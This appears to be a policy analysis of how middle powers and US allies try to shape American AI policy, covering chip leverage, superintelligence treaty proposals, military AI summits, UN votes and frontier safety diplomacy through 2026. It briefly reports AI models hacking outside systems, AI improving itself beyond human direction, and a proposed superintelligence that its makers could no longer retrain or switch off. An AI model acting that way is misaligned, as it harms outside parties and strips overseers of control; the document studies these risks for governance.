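Some Americans may welcome outside pressure. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy advocate said at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 that people working on frontier models in California wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate". The remark is second-hand and the people are unnamed, so it deserves little weight on its own.

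Oladimeji, replying to Leicht's argument in an online forum, rejects the choice between national interest and global safety. A Nigerian official who understands how people misuse AI, and how oversight of it fails, can protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international talks. This argument is stronger for expertise than for leverage, because a government can use the same knowledge at home and in international talks but may be able to make a serious threat only once.

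Leicht is probably right about limits and too pessimistic about safety rules. The EU's duties for the most powerful models survived the amendments of July 2026, and several of the largest American developers have signed the code. A large fine would be the first real test of his prediction that Washington would step in if enforcement began to hurt.

### Chips for access

Some proposals would use the leverage to secure access first. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and make the United States overwhelmingly rich and powerful. It argues that Washington needs its allies' help to beat China, and that the allies should keep supplying chips only if they get equal access to the best models. It says they should also host data centres, invest in the AI companies and support American foreign policy.

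The plan needs a credible alternative to the United States, and Forethought thinks only China can provide one. Allies would have to be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China if Washington shut them out. That threat is least credible from the countries that make most of the chips and memory. Taiwan can hardly threaten to supply a government that claims its territory, and South Korea relies on American protection against North Korea, China's ally. The Dutch could make the threat more plausibly, but it would provoke the retaliation that Brookings describes.

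Forethought proposes that allies later demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the bargain. If the United States still seemed likely to dominate everyone, they should ask for a pause. Forethought expects that Washington might refuse, because pausing would mean giving up a lot if the risk of losing control of AI is low. The allies' last demand would be for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush other countries. Forethought admits that this would bind the United States only if Americans could no longer retrain the system or switch it off. An ally whose main aim was to keep AI under human control could not sensibly ask for that.

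The order of these demands also matters. Forethought says that allies will have less leverage the longer they wait to ask for restraints, because the United States will have pulled further ahead. Trading chips for access helps the United States pull ahead, so allies that ask for access first may give up their best chance of obtaining a limit.

Leicht's proposal in the 80,000 Hours interview is more modest. Allies would offer developers new data centres in exchange for the same commercial access that American customers get. A country that could bring a gigawatt of capacity online within one to two years would be offering something developers badly want. He would have allies make the deal with the companies rather than with the American government, because a government can reopen the bargain over an unrelated dispute. A developer with billions invested in, say, Australia would also have reason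 to lobby Washington against cutting off Australia's access.

Equal treatment protects an ally only when Americans have access and foreigners don't. It would not have given the allies access in June 2026, when Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks. A seller may raise its prices, which a buyer can guard against by keeping the ability to switch. It may ration supply when compute is short, which is less damaging to a country that buys from several providers in different places. Or it may cut the buyer off completely, and for that case he recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work and a slightly weaker model from a dependable ally as a fallback.

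An access contract could also include some safety rules. An ally about to use a model in its tax offices has the same reason as any customer to ask for the test results and for prompt notice of problems with the model elsewhere. Washington would find it harder to call these requests foreign interference, and the developer already has the information.

### Treaties without a superpower

Other proposals aim directly at a ban on superintelligence. The most obvious way to get one is through the two countries that might build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the United States and China lead a coalition, verify each other's compliance and serve as the first members of the coalition's governing council. Other states with particular leverage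 over AI development, possibly including the Netherlands, might join the council later, but middle powers would have little role in starting the coalition.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* reverses the order. Its treaty would take effect once members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population, even if no superpower had joined. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, as well as imports of AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, members would move from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence against the research.

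The proposal justifies such severe measures by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, but a country that automated AI research might gain a lead that nobody could close. By the time other countries saw the danger, it would be too late to catch up.

Parts of the design deal well with defection. The threshold makes each promise conditional on the others, and the fixed scale of penalties means all members act at once and share any retaliation. But the threshold would be hard to reach. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of the population. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. India has signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration and has shown little sign of wanting to isolate the United States economically.

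The later penalties are the least realistic part. A country that relies on American protection can't credibly promise to join an embargo of the United States, let alone claim a right to attack its laboratories. Leicht describes a plan of this kind, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, as "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps". According to the proposal itself, even complete isolation may not stop the superpowers once they think superintelligence is within reach.

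National bans are a more practical starting point. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then seek other states' support for a global ban. Such a law would stop nothing in most countries, because nobody there is close to building superintelligence, but in Britain it would at least bind Google DeepMind's work in London. That would give other governments some reason to take it seriously.

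In Canada, members of both houses of Parliament have backed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which asks the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban. An adviser at the Ottawa meeting doubted that Canada could achieve much alone and wanted to build a coalition first. If Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause, the adviser said, "nothing would happen". That seems right, but some country has to start the coalition, and a law that restrains its own companies is better evidence of commitment than a speech.

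### Four possible futures

The value of each request will depend on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) sort the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap in quality between the top models and free or inexpensive ones. This gives four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

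In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and one company or a small group is far ahead, with systems that others can't easily copy. The United States has the means and motive to keep the best ones for itself. A middle power's best hope may be a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider such chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing.

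An ally should choose what to ask for largely by how far American AI models are ahead of the alternatives. If the lead is large, access is very valuable. A limit is also most effective then, because only a few American companies would need restraining, but the United States would have the most to lose by agreeing. If the lead is small, an ally can download a model that is nearly as good, so it shouldn't give up much for access. A limit on American developers alone would achieve little, since others would soon build equally capable models.

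The speed of AI progress affects which instruments are worth using. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate might still be useful if progress is slow. If progress is fast, allies will have to rely on laws already in force and on contracts they can sign within months.

With a gap of some months, as at the end of 2026, access and limits are both uncertain bets. Test results and incident reports would be useful in all four scenarios, because a government needs to know what a model can do whether it rents the model, downloads it or wants to stop the next one. An ally should therefore ask for these first and keep its larger threats in reserve. If the gap grew to a year or more and Washington again restricted foreign access, the ally would have good reason to start using those threats.

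## Allied initiatives on military AI

Allies have worked on rules for military AI longer than on rules for frontier models. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, began in 2014. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI in general, including software that sorts intelligence or suggests targets to an officer. The United States went along with much of this work until 2025, when it began voting against it.

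### Three summits

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in The Hague and drew about 2,000 delegates (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). In its Call to Action, REAIM (2023) recognised that each state uses military AI differently and asked for further discussion of the benefits and risks. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 states agreed to the Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The United States and China could both sign because the text required neither to change anything.

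The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific Blueprint for Action. According to *International Guidelines for Military AI*, the blueprint called on governments to keep people in control of military AI, assess the risks carefully and prevent anyone from using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, but China and about 30 others did not.

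Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. The 20 principles in its text, Pathways to Action, affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, robust testing and training for operators. They also encouraged governments to share information about their oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". Just 35 of the 85 countries present signed that day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 countries in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that at least one of them had endorsed each of the earlier texts, and doubts whether there will be a fourth summit.

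These principles went little further than what Washington had accepted in Seoul, so its refusal probably had more to do with the change of president in January 2025 than with the text. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported from the summit that strained relations with the United States also made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Spain's list of endorsing countries includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. Poland and the three Baltic states, which all left the landmine treaty that winter, are missing. Finland also left the treaty but endorsed the summit text, so fear of Russia is at most part of the reason the other four did not.

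### The American declaration of 2023

The United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at The Hague. In it, Washington asked governments to review the legality of their AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their service lives, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration was not binding but was much more specific than the Call to Action.

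Allied pressure may have affected the declaration's timing, since the summit gave American officials a deadline and an audience of governments ready to sign something. But the ideas came largely from the Pentagon, which had reissued its directive on autonomous weapons three weeks earlier. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not say that a person must approve each strike. Governments that endorsed the declaration were therefore mostly endorsing what the United States already did. The declaration also gave cautious allies an alternative to a treaty, which Austria and many developing countries wanted and Washington opposed. Its main purpose was probably to set softer terms than a treaty would.

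The United States consulted other governments and issued a revised version of its February text in November 2023. About 30 countries joined at first, and nearly 60 had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The revision removed a clause saying that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul blueprint included such a clause ten months later, which made the allies' text stronger on this point than the American one. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but the clause required no new commitment from it because it had already made the same promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

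### Votes in New York

Austria has pushed for rules on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its first resolution passed in committee in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists the opponents as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. The United States voted in favour then and again in 2024, when the committee vote was 161 to 3, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

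In December 2025 the full Assembly passed Austria's third resolution by 164 votes to 6, and this time the United States voted no. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the other opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. No other NATO member voted against it, though Poland and Türkiye abstained, and neither did Japan, South Korea or Australia.

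The resolution asked governments to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots was disappointed by such a modest request (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Although the request was modest, Belgium was the only NATO member to co-sponsor the resolution. Most allies were willing to vote against Washington but did not want to be co-sponsors.

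In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a resolution to bring the summits' discussion of military AI into the UN. The United States voted for it that year and against it in 2025. The Dutch delegate explained that the main addition in 2025 was three days of informal talks in Geneva (United Nations transcript). The American delegation said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The 2025 version passed by 167 votes to 5.

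Another resolution, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain and France, both nuclear-armed, joined the United States in voting no, even though all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Britain and France probably objected to other states setting conditions on their arsenals, much as the United States objects to rules on its AI.

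### Geneva, November 2026

The Assembly can't write a treaty by resolution, so supporters also needed a place to negotiate. They had been using the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose consensus rule had already blocked them on landmines and cluster munitions. The Netherlands chaired the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons, and all 128 member states agreed on the group's report on 5 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister called the report an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though American and Russian objections had weakened it considerably.

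States next had to decide whether to start negotiating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft treaty due the same year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict mandate (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks*, 2026). A Peruvian diplomat who was to chair part of the conference suggested a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028.

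Support for a binding agreement was weaker than the votes in New York implied. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries backed a resolution there on 29 October. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement, but only a little over 70 ready to start negotiating one. About a dozen supported the one-year deadline.

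The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text. In its paper of 4 November, summarised in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, it argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, which is hard to reconcile with spending five years on them. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. That is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against the approach many treaty supporters favoured, which would ban weapons that people can't adequately control and regulate the rest. The strongest American argument was that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. Allied forces would then have to fight beside Americans under different rules, though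 this may happen without a treaty too.

The conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters kept weakening the text on the last night to win over the two countries. They first gave up the promise of a treaty, and by 2 a.m. they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and left out the prohibitions. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the final text leaves open whether the rules will be binding, and the target date is 2028.

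Russia's refusal also meant that the United States did not have to decide whether to block the 2 a.m. text on its own, against most of its European allies. Nobody knows whether it would have done so. A consensus forum is therefore a poor test of how firmly a great power will resist its allies when its rival is just as opposed to the text.

Løvold concludes that supporters will have to continue elsewhere, as Canada did with landmines in 1996. They would start with fewer American allies than they had in Geneva. Belgium was the only NATO member in the group of seven, and France, Germany and Italy had asked for negotiations inside the convention, a much smaller step than negotiating outside it. Armies also have more reason to want autonomous weapons than they had to keep mines. Drones are central to the war in Ukraine, and a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams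 its radio link.

### What moved Washington

The allies' most visible gain was on the timetable. In Geneva, the United States asked for five years and accepted a target date two years away, though either it or Russia can still block the result. The 2023 and 2024 summits probably led the United States to issue its declaration earlier and repeat its promise on nuclear weapons. But there is no good evidence that any of these initiatives made the United States cancel a weapon or change how its forces choose targets.

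The 2025 resolutions and the A Coruña text mostly recorded disagreement. Washington had supported very similar texts a year or two earlier, so the allies had been relying on a sympathetic administration, as Macmillan had relied on Kennedy. Their texts may still save time if a later president wants to support them. Until then, allied forces will have to fight alongside Americans without common rules.

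### One coalition, two rules

Suppose a Dutch brigade joins an American-led coalition. Its government requires a Dutch officer to examine and approve every strike. The American rules let a commander approve a type of target, such as rocket launchers, in a certain area for six hours, and armed drones then attack anything their software recognises as a launcher. A Dutch reconnaissance drone films a truck. The coalition's shared software combines the video with American radio intercepts, identifies the truck as a launcher and sends its position to an American drone. The drone destroys the truck in a strike that depended on Dutch video but that no Dutch officer approved.

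The brigade has not clearly broken any law. No treaty bans such weapons, so there is no treaty ban on assisting with them and no clause on joint operations like Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Under general international law, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state act unlawfully, but the American strike may have been lawful. The requirement for human approval is therefore a Dutch policy, and the government has to decide how far it extends, which would be much harder after finding out that the truck was carrying a family.

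The Netherlands needs to decide first how its data may be used, because the brigade can't take its video back once the software has combined it with other sources. It could label the data so that the software may use it to warn troops or inform an officer, but not to launch an attack automatically. American commanders might reject this as too slow, and the labels might be lost when the software merges sources. A log of every strike that used Dutch data, open to Dutch investigators, would be easier to obtain. The agreement should also settle whether the United States may train targeting software on the footage, since that software could be in use long after the brigade has gone home.

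The American system can also suggest targets for Dutch guns. If it suggests 60 an hour and an officer needs five minutes to examine each one, the brigade needs five officers working at once. A single officer would have to leave 48 unexamined every hour, or spend only a minute on each and mostly trust the software. Before the brigade deploys, the government should therefore set the number of officers and the evidence they must see. That evidence should include the original images, because a label and a confidence score are not enough to judge a target.

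Allies have had some authority over targeting before. Countries in past coalitions have given one of their officers a "red card", the right to keep their own forces out of a particular strike. But a red card does not stop the Americans from carrying out the strike themselves. An ally should ask that no American weapon choose targets without the ally's commander's consent in the area where the ally has troops. It has a strong case because the software could mistake its soldiers for the enemy.

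The ally also has to decide what its soldiers may request under fire. A soldier who gives the position of an enemy gun and asks for a strike on it has made the human choice that the Dutch rule requires, even if an American drone steers itself to the target. A request for drones to search a village and attack whatever they find would leave that choice to the software. Defence against missiles needs an exception, because nobody can approve each shot in the few seconds available. The Dutch navy has long used Goalkeeper, a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, but an officer can decide when to switch it on and what it may engage.

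Allies that host bases also have to decide what to allow from their territory. American drone operations have relied on a relay station at Ramstein in Germany, and Yemenis who lost relatives in a strike sued the German government. In July 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected their complaint, but accepted that Germany could have a duty to protect people abroad if its link to the attacks was strong enough and there was a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. A host government should therefore ask to be told before autonomous weapons, or the computers that direct them, arrive at a base, and ask for enough information about their use to know whether such a danger exists. It should also tell its parliament what it has agreed, because such arrangements can leak, as Britain's arrangement over American cluster munitions did.

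## Allied diplomacy on frontier AI safety, 2025 to 2026

Private companies build most frontier AI, so allies that want it made safer have to influence firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the American government. Britain began this diplomacy in November 2023 with a summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration imposed no obligations, and the allies have since tried, with little success, to turn it into binding requirements for developers.

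### Paris and New Delhi

France and India chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, which spent more time on jobs, energy and investment than on dangerous models. Around 60 countries, including China, Japan, Canada and Australia, signed a declaration calling for AI that is open, ethical, safe and sustainable, but it specified no actions for developers. The United States refused to sign, and Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

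Britain also refused. Its government said the text offered too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Both complaints were fair, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* also suggested that a narrower effort on security risks might be more practical. But The Geopolitics describes Britain as following the American lead, and refusing suited a government that hoped to avoid American tariffs. Any ministers who expected better treatment in return did not get it in June 2026, when Washington cut off Britain's access to Anthropic's best models along with everyone else's.

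India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. The American position had not changed, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because everything in it was voluntary.

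Both summits relied on persuasion, with a text open for everybody to sign. The United States signed in New Delhi without accepting any restraint, which suggests that an American signature is a poor measure of success.

### New York, September 2026

By the time of the UN General Assembly, the allies had learned from the June cutoff how little say they had over American AI. On 21 September Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control of the technology. More than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. The appeal was a first step towards writing rules without the United States. But none of the five countries named here has a frontier developer to restrain, so the appeal depended on influencing governments that had not joined it.

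President Donald Trump responded the next day, telling the Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Stan, 2026, *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*). He wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Gold contrasted this position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

Andy Burnham, who had become British Prime Minister in July, spoke a few hours after Trump. He promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. He had told reporters the day before that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its expertise and its relations with the EU, the United States and China. Trump had called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX". Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham did not want to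 be a "doom-monger" and planned to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

Burnham took care to show loyalty to Washington. In the same speech, he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure but gave no details. Carter's *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (2026) reported both the partnership and Burnham's offer to act as a bridge. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that, days before Burnham took office, British diplomats tried to assure Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms.

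Such reassurance is sensible for an ally that fears abandonment, and Macmillan did much the same when he praised the Nassau agreement before asking Kennedy for a test ban. But it weakened Burnham's bargaining position, because regulating American companies in Britain was one of the few things he could have threatened to do, and his diplomats played it down before he had asked for anything.

### The Paris Call and the UN deadline

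France tried a different approach on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing of models "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

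The Paris Call is another attempt to write rules without the US government, but with some American companies taking part. A developer decides for itself when to test a model and whom to warn about a fault, at least until its government intervenes, so six governments could get promises from leading American developers without asking Washington. The states that banned landmines could not do this, because armies, not companies, decide whether to use a mine.

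Those promises are weak, however. The phrase "where appropriate" lets the developer decide when outside testing happens, and OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside testers. The two companies would also have trouble keeping a promise that Washington disliked, as the September dispute over British testing showed. The Paris Call will mean more if a signatory warns a foreign government about an incident that American officials preferred to keep quiet.

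On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres does not speak for America's allies, but his deadline could help them. A fixed date helped the landmine campaign, but Axworthy also had a group of committed governments and soon a draft treaty, neither of which Guterres had when he made his call.

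The UN General Assembly offers a way around an American veto. In February 2026 it approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Most American allies were willing to outvote Washington on a panel that studies AI, but they would find it harder to do so on a body that inspects American laboratories. The Assembly also has no power to make developers admit inspectors.

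### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham set out his own plan to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. The day before, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to warn him that nobody knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They also described how far AI had taken over the work of building AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

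Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists in roughly these terms:

1. AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
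4. AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails, disclosure and independent testing, are the two least demanding kinds of request an ally can make. The fourth is too general for anyone to oppose. The first could limit development if it required developers to stop work on systems they cannot control. As worded, it describes a result but not what a developer must do to reach it.

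The guardrails also need to cover AI that companies use internally. Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself without human direction, and a developer could bring this about with a model it never sells, so tests before release would come too late. The independent experts would have to examine models that developers use only for their own research, and the developers would have to say how much of that research the models do. Companies will resist this much more than tests of a finished product, because it would show outsiders how they work.

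The timetable is tight. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, after which Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham hopes for agreement at the summit in Manchester in November 2027, but he accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards sooner (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker thinks this timeline could shift dramatically (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

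Burnham is relying on persuasion and following the model of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. Brown brought the members together in London in April 2009 to strengthen financial regulation. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because banks had already failed in many countries by then and the American government wanted the others' help. Burnham is asking an American president to act before the disaster Burnham fears, and the president doubts it will happen.

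Burnham also told the MPs that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for comprehensive legislation in September. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling in October to agree how far its rules should go. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model.

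Britain is asking the G20 to accept independent checks that British law does not require. In the landmine campaign, by contrast, many governments changed their own policy before the treaty existed. Britain is unusually well placed to set an example because Google DeepMind does much of its work in London. A short law giving the institute access to models developed or sold in Britain would show that the government is serious about these checks. It would also annoy Washington, which may be why Burnham prefers to wait.

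### What Washington said, and what it accepted

The Trump administration consistently opposed global AI rules for most of 2026. A State Department official rejected a global framework in June. On 1 September, American officials told a G20 meeting of commerce ministers and industry leaders in North Carolina that governments should take a hands-off approach to AI (The News International, *US pushes ‘hands-off’ AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry*, 2026). A White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Trump repeated the message at the UN three weeks later.

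In late September Trump began to accept that somebody should check the developers. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page joint voluntary commitment. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

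In October, Trump's AI task force went a little further and said developers must report security incidents. The US government also dropped its objection to early British testing.

The talks with China produced the biggest change in language. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not specify them. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

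US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. That would go well beyond the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But according to Voice of America, neither government included the commitment Bessent described in a written statement. American diplomats were still opposing a binding text at the UN weapons talks in Geneva that same month.

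By December, Washington had accepted voluntary audits, incident reports and a channel to Beijing, but no multilateral rule and no limit on what American developers may build. The accepted measures overlap a good deal with Burnham's second and third guardrails.

### Did the allies cause the change?

The timing makes it somewhat plausible that allied pressure contributed to the accord. Trump met Burnham on 22 September, a day after the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, and the companies signed the accord a week later. But the accord gave foreign governments no role, and Trump had just told the Assembly that he rejected what the allies wanted. He had also invited developers to submit new models for government testing on 2 June, before the June cutoff and before Burnham took office.

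Incidents explain the accord better. Basu presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention the hacking of governments by AI agents and attempts by terrorists to turn language models into weapons. After a series of incidents, one would expect a government to adopt a rule on reporting them.

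This also fits the argument Chatham House (2026) made in March that international coordination on AI was close to impossible under current conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first. Chatham House advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might change this. Britain's behaviour supports the point. According to Enikos, Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in his Cabinet. He announced his four guardrails shortly after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably made possible.

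American voters were worried too. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. Trump faced midterm elections on 3 November, so he had good reason to be seen acting on safety in September. Public opinion moves too slowly to explain why he acted that week, but it probably made the incidents more politically dangerous for him.

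AI companies mostly lobbied the other way. At the start of September, Kratsios and the heads of AI companies asked the G20 for light regulation, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Lobbying therefore does little to explain why Washington moved, but it may explain why the result was a page of voluntary promises. The companies were not united, since Amodei had argued for slowing frontier development.

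Bargaining with China best explains the talk of joint guardrails. Trump and Xi met without the allies, and each had something to gain from the other. A channel for reporting incidents would help Washington find out about a dangerous Chinese model, which no agreement with Britain or Norway could do. Trump could also present a deal with Xi as his own achievement more easily than a text negotiated by 80 countries.

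The allies may have had an indirect effect on those talks. If most of America's allies want controls on AI and Xi says he does too, the United States risks making China look like the more responsible power. American officials might have wanted to prevent that, but there is no direct evidence that they did, and they would have had enough reason to talk to China anyway.

Allied pressure is most likely to have mattered in the smallest case, the restored access for British testers. Other causes are enough to explain the other outcomes. The allies will deserve more credit if internal records from September 2026 show that officials cited the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, as the minutes of 1958 show that officials then cited allied opinion on nuclear tests.

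### Should Britain wait for Washington?

Britain has to decide what to do if the United States refuses the Manchester Compact. Chatham House urged it in October to help other middle powers cooperate, and argued in December that Britain could use the G20 to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but would need the support of the United States and China. Britain would like to do both, but a broker has to stay acceptable to Washington and Beijing, while the organiser of a smaller group has to be willing to go ahead against their wishes.

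The argument for Britain acting as a broker between the United States and China is that their companies build nearly all frontier models, so a pact that binds neither country would not restrict the most dangerous work. Britain can also cite its success in getting both countries to sign the Bletchley Declaration.

Beijing may doubt that Britain would be a neutral mediator. Burnham called Britain America's closest ally in the same speech as his offer to mediate, and in November Britain signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. The United States and China may also not need a mediator, because they already have their own dialogue. Macmillan helped bring about the Moscow talks of 1963 but had little part in them once they began.

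The case for a smaller group is that it can start at once. In April, Britain was already planning to work with France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Their testers could agree on common methods without anyone else's approval. Their governments could require the same incident reports from every developer that sells to their citizens, which would be much harder for a company to avoid than a rule in one country. Brookings warns that middle powers that build no framework of their own tend to fall back on Washington's.

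Such a group could not reach a model that an American company keeps for its own use, and it would risk Washington again stopping British testers from seeing new models early. A recent G20 dispute shows how Washington might respond. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the summit in Johannesburg, and nearly all the other members adopted a declaration without it. Trump then refused to invite South Africa to the summit in Miami. Britain has much more to lose from a dispute with Washington than South Africa did.

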